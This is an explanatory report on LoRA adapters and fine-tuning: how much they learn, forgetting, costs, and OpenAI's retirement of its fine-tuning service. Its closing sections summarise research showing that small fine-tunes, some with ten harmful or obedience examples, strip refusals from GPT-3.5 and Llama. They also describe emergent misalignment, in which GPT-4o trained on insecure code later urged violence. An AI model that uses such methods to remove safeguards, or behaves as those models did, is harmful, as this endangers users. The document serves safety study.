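Schulman's experiments included reinforcement learning, which trains a model on rewards. The model wrote several solutions to each mathematics problem, a program checked the final answers, and a policy gradient method made the successful solutions more likely. With the best learning rate for each condition, a rank-1 adapter matched the accuracy of full fine-tuning on two sets of problems, within the noise of such runs. On a larger and harder set, adapters of different ranks and full fine-tuning progressed almost identically. The adapted models also learned to backtrack and check their own work, as the fully fine-tuned models did.

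The report explains this with a count of information. One experiment used about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts at each. If every attempt yields one bit, the total is

$$10{,}000 \times 32 \times 1 = 320{,}000 \text{ bits},$$

or 40 kilobytes. A rank-1 adapter for that model has almost ten times as many weights as there are bits to store.

The count rests on the assumption of one bit per attempt. For each attempt, a policy-gradient method computes an update of the form

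$$G = S \times \text{Adv}.$$

$S$ is the direction in which to move the weights to make that attempt more likely, and $\text{Adv}$, the advantage, is the attempt's score minus the average score for the same problem. $S$ depends on the model and its attempt but not on the scoring rule, so all new information about which answers are good comes through the single number $\text{Adv}$. If $\text{Adv}$ can take $b$ distinguishable values, one attempt supplies at most $\log_2 b$ bits, which is 1 bit for two values and 4 bits for sixteen. Even at 4 bits per attempt, the experiment would supply 1.28 million bits, less than half the number of weights in the adapter.

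Schulman's report says the assumption may hold only for policy-gradient methods. An algorithm that also trained the model to predict what happens next in its environment could extract much more from each attempt. The bound also covers only how much the scores can teach, not whether the adapter will learn it. If the model never solves a problem, the advantage is always zero and the model learns nothing from it at any rank.

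Hugging Face, which hosts open models, repeated the Thinking Machines Lab experiment with its TRL training software. The company trained SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion weights, for 500 steps on mathematics problems. The rank-1 adapter used a learning rate ten times higher than full fine-tuning, and its average reward followed the same curve. This supports the original result, though only for reward on the training problems in a short run.

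A rank-1 adapter can also learn much of a reasoning skill from examples. Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025), in *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, trained one on a Qwen model with 32 billion weights, using 1,000 worked solutions by DeepSeek R1, a stronger reasoning model. The adapter had less than 0.03% as many weights as the base. On problems from the 2024 AIME, a hard American school mathematics competition, the base scored 23%, the adapted model 50% and a fully fine-tuned model 60%. On graduate-level science questions, the scores were 49%, 58% and 59%. At every token, the adapter's entire effect passes through 448 numbers, one for each matrix it adapts. Because the adapter is so small, the base probably already had most of the mathematics and science it needed, and the adapter probably changed how it approached problems.

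### When a higher rank makes things worse

Kazakov and Javat (2026), in *Structure Over Scale*, agree that low ranks suffice for reinforcement learning but found that high ranks can fail completely. They trained an 8-billion-weight Qwen3 model on 5,399 hard problems drawn from the larger dataset that Schulman's report used. Accuracy was 79.3% at rank 1, 77.3% at rank 32 and 73.1% at rank 64, but only 4.7% at rank 128 and 2.3% at rank 256. Larger batches did not prevent the failure at high ranks, and the drop came at the same point in a second run with different random numbers.

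Schulman's high-rank adapters did not collapse. Kazakov and Javat attribute the difference to the training recipe, including batch size, the number of updates and how the learning rate changes over time. They used the same recipe for every rank, whereas Schulman picked the best learning rate for each condition. Their result is therefore weak evidence that high-rank adapters cannot learn from rewards, but it is good evidence that extra capacity does not prevent collapse when a customer uses default settings.

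Kazakov and Javat also ran the experiment on two other models of the same size as the Qwen model. The best LoRA score was 2.7% on Llama 3.1 and 2.3% on Apertus. They note that Qwen3 was originally trained on about 36 trillion tokens, against about 15 trillion for the other two, and hypothesize that the scores are linked to training scale. If they are right, what the adapter could achieve depended on what its base model had already learned, rather than on the adapter's size.

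The later paper *SRPO* (2026) goes beyond the one-bit assumption by giving the model feedback on individual tokens as well as a final score, so each attempt carries more information. A rank-128 adapter still reached 97.8% of the accuracy of full fine-tuning on the 2024 AIME problems. The survey by Li and colleagues covers a different goal, reinforcement learning from people's preferences between replies. In the experiment it describes, LoRA matched or slightly outperformed full fine-tuning on a 7-billion-weight Llama model.

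### Large bodies of new material

The main evidence on the other side is older. In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) trained a 7-billion-weight Llama 2 model separately on programming and mathematics. For each subject, they used either up to 20 billion tokens of raw text, such as Python code or mathematical web pages, or 73 to 103 million tokens of questions with answers. They then tested the models on short programming problems or school mathematics problems. The table shows the best scores of full fine-tuning and of the rank-256 adapter, the largest they tried.

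| Training material | Test | Rank-256 adapter | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw Python code | Programming | 22.4% | 26.3% |
| Raw mathematical text | Mathematics | 20.3% | 29.3% |
| Programming questions and answers | Programming | 49.8% | 49.7% |
| Mathematics questions and answers | Mathematics | 63.4% | 64.2% |

The adapter did about as well as full fine-tuning when trained on questions and answers, but clearly worse when trained on raw text. With Python code, full fine-tuning on 4 billion tokens did about as well as the adapter on 20 billion, and the gap grew with more data.

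The capacity estimate is reasonably consistent with this. A rank-256 adapter for a model of about this size has up to 700 million weights, so it could store about 1.4 billion bits, while 20 billion tokens may contain up to 20 billion bits. In the code experiment, results for different ranks began to differ clearly after the first billion tokens. Schulman accepts Biderman's result for datasets of this size and disputes only its relevance to ordinary customisation, which uses far less data.

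The estimate is less accurate for the smaller programming dataset. Its 73 million tokens should fit easily in a rank-64 adapter, which has well over 100 million weights on this model. Yet after four passes through the data, that adapter solved 41.7% of the programming problems and a rank-16 adapter solved 35.8%, while the best fully fine-tuned model solved 49.7%.

The groups may disagree partly because they measured different things. Schulman's report compared log loss, which changes smoothly, while Biderman and colleagues counted programs that passed their tests. Two models with almost the same loss can differ noticeably on such a count, and Baseten says it has seen small differences in loss lead to significant differences on the task itself. A furniture shop cares whether the reply is right, so the second kind of measure is closer to what it is paying for. However, Biderman's group also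 found that low-rank adapters matched full fine-tuning on tests of conversation, mathematics and general knowledge when trained on a mixed dataset of chat and general instructions.

### Why an adapter can lag with room to spare

LoRA's training procedure explains some of the shortfall. Write $G$ for the gradient, the table of adjustments that would reduce the error fastest, and $\eta$ for the learning rate. In its simplest form, one step of full fine-tuning changes $W$ by $-\eta G$. One step of LoRA adjusts $A$ and $B$ instead. Leaving out the scaling factor, the effect on the combined matrix is

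$$W'_{\text{new}} = W' - \eta\,(G A^{\top} A + B B^{\top} G) + \eta^2\, G A^{\top} B^{\top} G.$$

The existing contents of $A$ and $B$ distort the adjustment. At the first step $B$ is zero, so only $-\eta\, G A^{\top} A$ remains. Take the refund adapter's $A = (0 \;\; 1)$ from the earlier example, and suppose the gradient is

$$G = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 3 & 4 \end{pmatrix}, \quad \text{so that} \quad G A^{\top} A = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 2 \\ 0 & 4 \end{pmatrix}.$$

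Full fine-tuning would change all four weights, but the adapter changes only the right-hand column. Training can later turn $A$ towards other input features, but this takes extra steps.

*LoFT* (Tastan, Laskaridis and colleagues, ICLR 2026) aims to remove these distortions. It updates $A$ and $B$ in turn, which eliminates the last term, and rescales each update to match the full update as closely as the current adapter allows. It also corrects the running averages of past gradients used to smooth training steps, because LoRA's averages mix gradients computed with different values of $A$ and $B$. At full rank, the method is identical to ordinary full fine-tuning.

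On eight tests of common-sense reasoning, ordinary rank-16 LoRA averaged 68.7% with a Llama 2 model of 7 billion weights. LoFT averaged 80.5% at rank 16 and 74.9% at rank 1, so it beat ordinary LoRA even with a sixteenth of the adapter weights. With Llama 3, LoFT's advantage at rank 16 was much smaller (85.6% against 85.0%), and LoFT at rank 1 scored lower than ordinary LoRA at rank 16. Tastan and colleagues report that LoFT needs up to about 26% more memory than LoRA.

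Given these results, an adapter's rank is not a reliable guide to the most it can learn. A provider could change its training software and produce variants that learn more from the same data, with adapter files of the same size. Anyone relying on small adapters to keep variants close to the base model would have to check whether they still do after such a change.

### Equal scores can hide different changes

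Biderman's group also measured how much existing ability the models lost in training, using three tests of common sense and school science unrelated to the new subject. After training on raw code, the fully fine-tuned model averaged 54.5% on these tests and the rank-256 adapter averaged 61.7%. After training on programming questions and answers, the fully fine-tuned model averaged 41.4% and a rank-64 adapter 50.9%. For mathematics, the adapter's advantage nearly disappeared at rank 256. Adapters with higher ranks generally learned more and forgot more.

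An adapter that preserves more of the base model's abilities than full fine-tuning can still weaken them. In *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025), ordinary LoRA improved a model's performance on its new task but substantially reduced its performance on the original subjects. Adding a penalty on changes to the weights recovered about 4 percentage points.

Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, looked for the cause in the weights. Any matrix is a sum of simple pieces, each of which responds to one pattern in the input and pushes the output in one direction with a certain strength. (Mathematicians call the directions singular vectors and the strengths singular values.) Full fine-tuning slightly changed the base model's strongest pieces, while LoRA often added strong new pieces unlike any in the original matrix, which the researchers named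 intruder dimensions. They found them in Llama 2 adapters up to rank 256, and in smaller models that scored the same on the task with LoRA as with full fine-tuning.

These new pieces, the intruder dimensions, harmed what the model knew before. Across training runs on one of the smaller models, the number of intruder dimensions correlated strongly with forgetting (a rank correlation of 0.97) but had no significant relation to accuracy on the new task. Shuttleworth and colleagues then weakened only the strongest intruder in each matrix. In one Llama 2 model trained on mathematics, reducing it to 30% of its strength removed a third of the forgetting and lowered test accuracy by 0.1%. Weakening pieces of similar strength that came from the base model made forgetting worse.

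The amount of damage depended on the training settings. With a low scaling factor $\alpha$, adapters reached the same accuracy on their own task but forgot much more. With a high learning rate, LoRA could forget more than full fine-tuning. The researchers also trained a small model on six tasks in a row, merging each adapter into the weights before starting a new one. At every rank, LoRA lost earlier abilities faster than full fine-tuning did, and the lowest ranks were worst. A provider that updates the furniture model this way could see good scores on furniture emails after each update while the model's other abilities decay.

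For the second test, a frozen variant, this means scores on the customer's own task cannot show how closely a new variant resembles the previous one. Two adapters may answer the shop's 2,000 test emails equally well and still differ on anything the emails did not cover. The most serious differences are changes in safety behaviour, for which the evidence is separate.

### What fits in an adapter

An adapter can easily learn a house style, a document format or a routine task, usually with a rank of 8 to 16 for datasets of tens of thousands of examples. It can also easily learn a narrow goal through reinforcement learning, provided that a program can score the results and the base model succeeds at least occasionally before training. For harder skills such as programming, an adapter may need a rank of 256 and careful settings to match full fine-tuning.

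A large body of new knowledge does not fit in a small adapter. Suppose a bank wants its model to learn an archive of 10 billion tokens. If each token takes 1 bit to store and each adapter weight holds 2 bits, storing the whole archive would take 5 billion adapter weights, or a rank of about 1,800 for an 8-billion-weight Llama model. At that rank, the adapter is nearly as large as the matrices it modifies. The bank might need only a fraction of the detail, but Biderman's raw-text experiments give little reason to expect a small adapter to capture as much as retraining would.

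General capability is even harder to add with an adapter. Biderman's adapters fell behind retraining every weight on 20 billion tokens, which is only about 0.1% of the text originally used to train Llama 3.1. No experiment described here used an adapter to turn a weak general model into a strong one, and the failures on Llama 3.1 and Apertus suggest that the base model limits what an adapter can achieve.

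An unchanged base therefore restricts its variants' knowledge much more than their behavior. The reinforcement runs needed at most tens of kilobytes of information to change how a model approaches mathematics problems. If the furniture shop rewards its adapter for selling extended warranties, the adapter would need very little capacity to store the resulting sales habits.

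## What businesses gain from customised variants

A small adapter can store the furniture shop's house style and its usual way of settling complaints. The shop could instead write better instructions for the base model or wait for the provider to release a better one. Whether an adapter is worth paying for depends on what the shop wants from a model that learns. It may want replies that fit its own task, the same replies faster and for less money, knowledge of recent changes in stock and prices, or the benefit of what the provider's system learns while serving other shops.

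Two alternatives to adapters change no weights. In prompting, the shop writes instructions, often with a few sample replies, and its software places them before every customer's email. In retrieval (also called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG), the software searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to the email and adds them to the input.

### Fit to one customer's task

Fine-tuning suits behaviour that is easier to show than to describe. OpenAI's developer guide *model optimization* recommends training on pairs of better and worse answers so that summaries focus on the right things and messages have the right tone. For specialised reasoning, such as medical diagnosis, it recommends training on experts' grades if the experts agree on the ideal answer.

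SK Telecom, a South Korean telephone company, spent several weeks with OpenAI fine-tuning GPT-4 for customer service in Korean. According to OpenAI's *Introducing improvements to the fine-tuning API and expanding our custom models program* (2024), the tuned model summarised conversations 35% better than GPT-4 and recognised what callers wanted 33% more accurately, while satisfaction scores rose from 3.6 to 4.5 out of 5. These figures come from OpenAI, which sold the service, and it did not report how much of the gain a carefully written prompt would have produced.

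Many teams now find that a prompt is enough. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 20 teams whose real users rely on AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks in several steps. Fourteen teams used off-the-shelf models with no further training, and two teams said the base models already met their needs. Five teams trained models on examples, but three of them did so only for large clients that had suitable data and could justify the cost. Four of the five also used untuned models in the same product. One team used a model trained by reinforcement learning, for scientific discovery.

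The furniture shop's needs probably divide in a similar way. A rule such as "offer an exchange before a refund" fits in one line of a prompt. The way its best staff calm a customer whose sofa arrived with a leg missing is harder to write down, and a model may learn it better by training on 5,000 old replies than from any instruction. The shop could get part of the same effect by putting 20 of those replies in the prompt, but it would pay for the model to process them again with every email.

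### Lower cost and less delay

The job-matching company Indeed fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to reduce that repeated payment. Indeed uses the model to write messages that explain to people why a particular vacancy might suit them, and fine-tuning let it cut the number of tokens in its prompts by 80%. OpenAI says this let Indeed grow from sending under a million messages a month to about 20 million.

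How much this saves depends on volume and price. Suppose fine-tuning cuts a prompt from 5,000 tokens to 1,000. OpenAI charged $2.00 per million input tokens for GPT-6.2 Sol, one of its larger models, on December 1, 2026, according to TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026). If the tuned model cost the same per token, a shop with 10,000 emails a month would save 40 million tokens, or $80 a month, and a company with 20 million messages a month would save $160,000.

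Price changes since 2024 have weakened this argument. Providers now discount text repeated at the start of many requests, because they can store the results of processing it. Sol's rate for such text is $0.10 per million tokens, so if all the removed instructions qualified, the larger company would save $8,000 a month and the shop $4. OpenAI also sells a small general model, GPT-6 Luna, for $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens, a twentieth of Sol's prices. A customer whose task Luna can handle gets that reduction without any training. But prices do not always fall. TecAdmin points out that OpenAI's recommended replacement for GPT-5 mini costs four times as much for input.

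Businesses can also save money by training a small model to do one job that would otherwise need a large one. *Distillation with Programmatic Data Curation*, a report by TensorZero, which makes software for running language models, compares fine-tuned models with OpenAI's 2025 model GPT-4.1 on four kinds of task: extracting data from text, following instructions to move through a simulated room, answering questions that require several searches, and using software tools to help customers of a shop and an airline. Every fine-tuned model had a lower cost per success than GPT-4.1, meaning the cost of an attempt divided by the success rate. According to the report's title, running costs were 5 to 30 times lower.

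TensorZero has a commercial interest in this result, and its measure leaves out what a failure costs. Say a tuned small model charges 1 cent per email and succeeds 60% of the time, while a large model charges 10 cents and succeeds 90% of the time. The small model costs 1.7 cents per success and the large one 11.1 cents. But if a member of staff must sort out each failure and this costs 50 cents, the average email costs

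$$1 + 0.4 \times 50 = 21 \text{ cents}$$

with the small model and

$$10 + 0.1 \times 50 = 15 \text{ cents}$$

with the large one. In this example the small model is the cheaper choice only if a failure costs less than 30 cents. For sorting job adverts it may well cost less, but a wrong refund costs much more.

Many of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed said the cost of running the model was negligible compared with the salaries of the doctors and engineers whose time it saved, so they had little reason to economise on it. Response time mattered to fewer teams but gave them a stronger reason to train. Three of the four teams with a firm limit on response time had tuned their models' weights. Four cases are too few for a general rule, but the pattern makes sense, since a voice assistant has to answer at the speed of conversation and a small tuned model can reply sooner than a large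 general one. In Pan and colleagues' separate survey, by contrast, 66% of the deployed agents could take minutes or longer to respond.

### Up-to-date knowledge

Suppose the furniture shop shortens its returns period from 30 days to 14. An adapter trained on last year's replies may keep stating 30 days until somebody retrains it. With retrieval, an employee edits one document and the next reply can use the new rule without any change to the weights.

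Ted Sanders of OpenAI gave similar advice in 2023, in a passage that the programmer Simon Willison quoted on his blog. He wrote that fine-tuning is better for teaching specialised tasks or styles and less reliable for recalling facts, and he compared putting knowledge in the input to taking an exam with open notes. His reasoning still holds for facts that change often, because an adapter's knowledge is only as recent as its last training run.

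Retrieval supplies passages but leaves the model to interpret them, which may not work for a field with its own way of reasoning. Harvey, a company that makes AI tools for lawyers, tried prompting, retrieval and ordinary fine-tuning for questions about American case law before it turned to a custom model. OpenAI then changed every step of the training process and added the equivalent of 10 billion tokens of material, far too much for a small adapter. OpenAI reported in 2024 that lawyers preferred the custom model's answers to those of untuned GPT-4 97% of the time, but GPT-4 is now far behind current models.

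Models mostly gain new general knowledge, such as knowledge about a new programming language or last year's scientific results, when the provider trains a new base model. Until then, a business with a fixed base has to supply that knowledge through retrieval.

### Lessons from other customers

A human employee who has handled complaints at ten shops brings that experience to the eleventh, but customer adapters do not share what they learn. If a furniture shop's adapter learns that people who ask about stock usually want a delivery date, this changes only that shop's replies. A lighting shop whose customers ask the same thing needs its own adapter to learn this separately.

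A provider could pool such lessons in a shared adapter, like the field-wide layer that Li, Wang and colleagues proposed, or use customers' conversations to train its next base. Either needs the customers' permission. One team that Pan and colleagues interviewed processes medical records, and its contract bars the model provider from training on its data. Many other businesses have similar reasons for caution, since 69% of the deployed agents in the survey retrieve confidential information. These customers are paying partly for the separation between adapters.

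A company that owns both its product and the relationship with its users has more freedom. The maker of a coding assistant, for example, can train one model on how all its users respond to suggestions, which improves the next version for everyone. Laurie Voss of Arize, which sells monitoring tools for AI systems, says that a small group of companies, such as the coding-tool makers Cursor and Cognition, now trains more than ever. He says these companies run continuous reinforcement learning with their own machine-learning teams (Sawers, 2026, *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning*). Most businesses lack the staff and traffic for this, so they get lessons pooled from many users when a provider releases a new base model.

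### OpenAI closes its fine-tuning service

OpenAI opened self-serve fine-tuning for GPT-3.5 in August 2023. By April 2024, thousands of organisations, including Indeed, had used it to train hundreds of thousands of models. OpenAI predicted at the time that the vast majority of organisations would eventually have customised models. In 2025 it was still telling businesses that an ordinary GPT model was like a shop-bought suit and a fine-tuned one like a tailored suit.

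On May 7, 2026, the company told developers that it was winding the service down. OpenAI set out a series of dates, and its retirement schedule for older models adds others that affect fine-tunes:

| Date | What changes |
|---|---|
| May 7, 2026 | Organisations that have never fine-tuned a model can no longer start |
| July 2, 2026 | Organisations that have not used a fine-tuned model in the past 60 days can no longer train new ones |
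| October 23, 2026 | Fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4.1 nano and o4-mini shut down |
| January 6, 2027 | The remaining customers lose the ability to train new models |
| January 14, 2027 | GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini shut down, along with their fine-tuned versions |

A fine-tuned model works only until OpenAI retires its base model. In *Deprecation notice*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one user lists the four models that end on January 14 as open to fine-tuning. A business that trained a GPT-4.1 variant in the first days of January 2027 would therefore have it for less than two weeks, unless it arranged dedicated computing capacity, which OpenAI says it may offer in some cases.

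A similar loss had happened before. When OpenAI replaced an older fine-tuning service, customers lost access in January 2024 to every model they had trained with it and had to train new ones, according to OpenAI's *Deprecations*.

OpenAI gave its reason in an email to developers, which Sawers quotes. The company wrote that newer models such as GPT-5.5 follow instructions and formats much better than earlier ones, and that prompting is now cheaper and faster. As a result, it said, "we’re seeing fewer use cases that require fine-tuning."

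Other people's explanations are guesses. A participant in the developer forum thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform* suspected a shortage of computing power and expected the service to return once new data centres opened. A user in another thread, *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, thought the company might be saving money. Rinat Abdullin, a consultant whom Sawers quotes, argues that fine-tuning works but takes too much time and money for both sellers and buyers compared with the alternatives.

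OpenAI's stated reason is plausible, because teams that had nothing to sell told Pan and colleagues much the same. But the fall in demand that the company describes may partly reflect the choice of models on offer. According to the first forum thread, customers could fine-tune only GPT-4.1 models with examples and only o4-mini with rewards, so anyone who wanted a recent model had to use it untuned. OpenAI has not published the usage figures needed to check this.

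The closure also reduces variation among models, though OpenAI did not give that as a reason. A few standard models replace many with different weights, and OpenAI recommends GPT-6 Luna as the replacement for all four models that retire in January 2027. Former customers can still make their systems behave differently through prompts and retrieved documents, but those differences are not passed on through model weights.

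Sawers notes that Google still offers fine-tuning for its Gemini models and that Amazon offers it for Anthropic's Claude. Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models through its own cloud, took the opposite course from OpenAI in February 2026. On the company's blog, davevoutila (2026) wrote in *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* that existing customers could keep training those two models, and claimed that hundreds of customers had put trillions of tokens through fine-tuned versions of them.

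Businesses can also train adapters on open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. The Llama and Qwen models in the experiments above are open-weight, and companies such as Baseten sell the computing and support to run such models. A business that wants a variant to stay as it was when tested can keep its own copy of the base model, which no provider can withdraw. A frozen variant on OpenAI's service was available only for as long as OpenAI chose to run it.

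### How many teams fine-tune

Recent surveys suggest that fine-tuning is a minority practice. In a 2025–2026 survey by DataTalks.Club, an online community for people who work with data, 29% of respondents said they used fine-tuning, compared with 76% for simple prompts and 71% for retrieval. *State of Agent Engineering*, a survey by LangChain, which sells tools for building agents, concludes that "Fine-tuning has not been widely adopted."

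The investment firm Amplify surveyed AI engineers in 2026 and received 1,048 responses (Yaron, 2026, *The 2026 State of AI Engineering*). To change a model's behaviour, most respondents still just update the prompt, and almost half use some form of retrieval (Amplify Partners, 2026, *the 2026 ai engineering report*).

Pan and colleagues found a similar share in their interviews, where six of 20 teams used some trained weights. Their summary presents the other 70% next to results from a survey of 86 systems, but the figure comes from the 20 interviews. Even if the 20 teams were a random sample, the true share of teams that tune could plausibly be anywhere from about 12% to 54%. The researchers actually started with their own professional contacts and worked outwards. None of the other surveys sampled firms at random either, so 30% is a rough figure for people who already build AI systems.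 The share among all businesses is probably much lower.

Counting teams may also understate how much tuned models are used. One customer like Indeed, with 20 million messages a month, accounts for as many messages as 2,000 shops with 10,000 emails each. Fifteen of the 20 teams also had no fixed set of test cases and relied on users' reactions and comparisons in live use. Without fixed test cases, a team would struggle to notice an improvement of a few percentage points, so some may have dismissed fine-tuning without a fair trial.

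### What happens when the base changes

The teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed gave another reason for avoiding training, which is that a new version of the base model makes them pay for it again. The refund example shows why. There the adapter changed the old base's scores for the input $(1, 1)$ from $(2, 3)$ to $(4, 3)$, so the refund won. Suppose the provider releases a new base whose matrix is

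$$W_{\text{new}} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The new base model gives the same input the scores $(2, 5)$. The adapter still adds $(2, 0)$, which makes $(4, 5)$, so the exchange now has the higher score. The shop's policy has reversed even though the adapter file is identical. The problem is worse in a real model, because the second number of the input may no longer stand for the same feature of the customer's email.

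In *ReLoRA*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested how well an adapter works after its base model is updated. They trained an adapter for a Llama model with 8 billion weights to answer the multiple-choice questions of MMLU, a test of general knowledge. They then simulated updates by training the base further on biomedical papers, product reviews, computer science papers and news, one after another. The old adapter did worse on each updated base than on the original, but it still beat the updated base with no adapter. Its performance did not fall steadily with each update, and it did better on the last updated base than on the other three.

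The comparison with no adapter is less informative than it looks. Without an adapter, the models in the main experiments scored 24 to 26% on MMLU, where guessing among the four options would score about 25%, and they scored close to the level of guessing on five other tasks. The adapters may have helped the models give answers in the expected form as much as they helped them find the answers.

A provider with many customers needs a lot of computing time to retrain every adapter from scratch when the base model changes. Xu and colleagues calculate that if one adapter takes about four hours on one GPU, 2,000 adapters take 8,000 GPU-hours per update. Their method, ReLoRA, shortens retraining by reusing the old adapter. It computes the difference between the new and old base models, compresses that difference into the form of an adapter, and searches for the best mix of it with the customer's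 existing adapter by trying 20 combinations on 512 examples. Training then starts from this mix, with a penalty that keeps the weights near the starting point at first and later loosens so that the adapter can improve further.

The starting mix mattered a great deal. In a preliminary test on sorting documents into 20 topics, combining the old adapter and the base's change at full strength gave 35.6% accuracy, and the best mix gave 77.2%. On a larger task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, ReLoRA reached the target accuracy of 91% in 8 hours, while training a new adapter from scratch took 71 hours. This 8.9-fold speed-up is the largest reported, and it depends on the choice of target. Training from scratch ended at 91.6%, so it passed 91% late in the run, and a slightly lower target would probably have shown a smaller gap. Average final accuracy across the six tasks was close,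 at 89.9% with ReLoRA and 88.8% from scratch.

These simulated updates were also mild. Xu and colleagues lacked the computing power to retrain the whole base, so they updated it with a rank-64 adapter. The new base was the old one plus a low-rank change, which is the easiest case for a method that compresses the change into an adapter. When a provider moves its customers from GPT-4.1 to GPT-6 Luna, the two models' matrices may have different shapes. In that case, the difference between them can't be computed, and the customer has to start again from its training examples and tests.

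Prompts also depend on the base model. One of the interviewed teams kept old models running alongside new ones because the updates broke its agent's workflow. But a team can rewrite a prompt in an afternoon, while a new adapter needs a training run and a full set of tests. A business that tunes heavily therefore has a reason to stay on an old base model, even though it misses the improvements in the new one.

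### Which uses justify an adapter

The evidence is good enough to recommend an adapter when the task is stable, the business has thousands of examples and can keep the same base model for years, and either volume is very high or replies must be fast. Job messages at Indeed's scale and clinical notes in a fixed template meet these conditions. The furniture shop handles 10,000 emails a month, has a changing returns policy and would save only a few dollars a month, so it would probably do better with a prompt and a searchable copy of its policies.

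For most teams in these surveys, it is therefore reasonable to claim that a business can get most of the value of learning while its base model stays fixed, but mainly because prompting and retrieval provide most of that value. Adapters add a smaller amount, concentrated in a minority of uses. The claim is weakest for lessons pooled across customers. None of the surveys estimate the value of these lessons, and a business with a fixed base model has to wait for the next release to get them. According to Voss, Cursor and Cognition have decided that waiting is worse than running a training team.

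## How much small fine-tunes can change a model's behaviour

A company that fine-tunes a model to write job messages wants only those messages to change. A small adapter does not guarantee this, because a low rank does not limit how much the adapter can change the model's behaviour, as the refund example showed. Since 2023, most experiments on how far a fine-tune's effects spread have measured safety by testing whether a customised model still refuses to help with crimes and whether it has begun to deceive people or give them dangerous advice.

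### Ordinary training data can weaken refusals

Developers train chatbots to refuse harmful requests, and this safety training is stored in the same weights that a later fine-tune adjusts. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) measured how much of it survives fine-tuning. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's service and retrained all 7 billion weights of Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat. They gave each model 330 harmful instructions in 11 categories that OpenAI's and Meta's usage policies prohibit. GPT-4 graded every reply from 1 to 5, with 5 the most harmful. The table shows the share of replies graded 5 before and after fine-tuning.

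| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-2-7b-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (general instructions with helpful answers) | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly (another general collection) | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |
| 10 openly harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 10 examples of an obedient character, with no harmful content | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 68.2% |

The starting rates differ because each test placed different standing instructions before the request. The last two rows describe deliberate attacks, and the one with ten harmful examples cost less than $0.20 on OpenAI's service. The first two rows are more worrying for an honest customer such as the furniture shop, because a single pass through ordinary helpful data weakened the refusals. Mixing 250 examples of proper refusals into the Alpaca data reduced GPT-3.5's rate from 31.8% to 21.8%, still four times its starting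 rate. Using 1,000 examples brought no further improvement.

Guan, Hu and colleagues (2025) later found, in *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety*, that some training examples do far more damage than others. They used the same Llama model, the same 330 instructions and full fine-tuning. The average grade was 1.18 before training and barely changed after training on 100 random examples, at 1.13 with Alpaca and 1.21 with Dolly. They then used a standard method for finding outliers to pick the 100 examples that would change the weights most. Training on these raised the average to 3.47 with Alpaca and 3.71 with Dolly, about the same as training on openly harmful data (3.55). The chosen examples contained nothing harmful, and commercial toxicity filters flagged far fewer of them than of a harmful dataset. Training with LoRA on the same examples also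 damaged Llama models with 13 and 70 billion weights.

Fine-tuning on the whole Alpaca collection raised the average grade from 1.18 to 1.38 in Guan's experiment and from 1.05 to 1.79 in Qi's, although both used the same base model and test. Training settings probably account for part of the gap, since Qi and colleagues found that higher learning rates and smaller batches generally caused more damage. A provider therefore can't judge the risk from the dataset alone.

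*Safety Offset Learning* (2026) offers an explanation of why fine-tuning on some harmless examples makes a model much less safe. The experiment used LoRA to fine-tune Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 100 examples from a cleaned version of Alpaca. Ordinary fine-tuning on these examples barely changed the model's safety score, from 1.01 to 1.00. The experimenters then kept the harmless answers but rewrote the instructions to make the untuned model refuse them more often, producing four sets with refusal rates of 6%, 18%, 49% and 88%. The model lost more safety when it was trained on sets with higher refusal rates.

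An honest business could weaken a model's safeguards without meaning to. Suppose many of the furniture shop's customers ask how to strip old varnish with strong solvents. A cautious base model sometimes refuses these questions, but the shop's staff always answer them. Fine-tuning on the staff's replies trains the model to answer questions it would have refused, and the effect may carry over to other subjects.

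Guan and colleagues point to a second mechanism. Safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of a reply, where the model starts to refuse or comply, so any data that changes how replies begin can undo it. Before they corrected for length, over 90% of the examples their method selected had extremely short answers.

The newest results on harmless data still conflict. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that ordinary LoRA training on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, substantially weakened the safety of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, though less than harmful data did. The same Llama model lost no safety when trained on the 100 Alpaca examples. Mathematics problems contain hardly anything a model would refuse, so the refusal mechanism cannot fully explain the GSM8K result. Many harmless fine-tunes change safety very little, but a customer cannot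 know in advance whether its own will be one of them.

### Narrow training that spreads

A model that loses its refusals complies with bad requests. Emergent misalignment is stranger: training on one narrow kind of bad example makes a model misbehave on unrelated subjects, even when nobody asks it to. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each with an answer that contained a security flaw and didn't mention it. When asked about subjects unrelated to programming, the model sometimes recommended violence or argued for eradicating humanity, according to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026).

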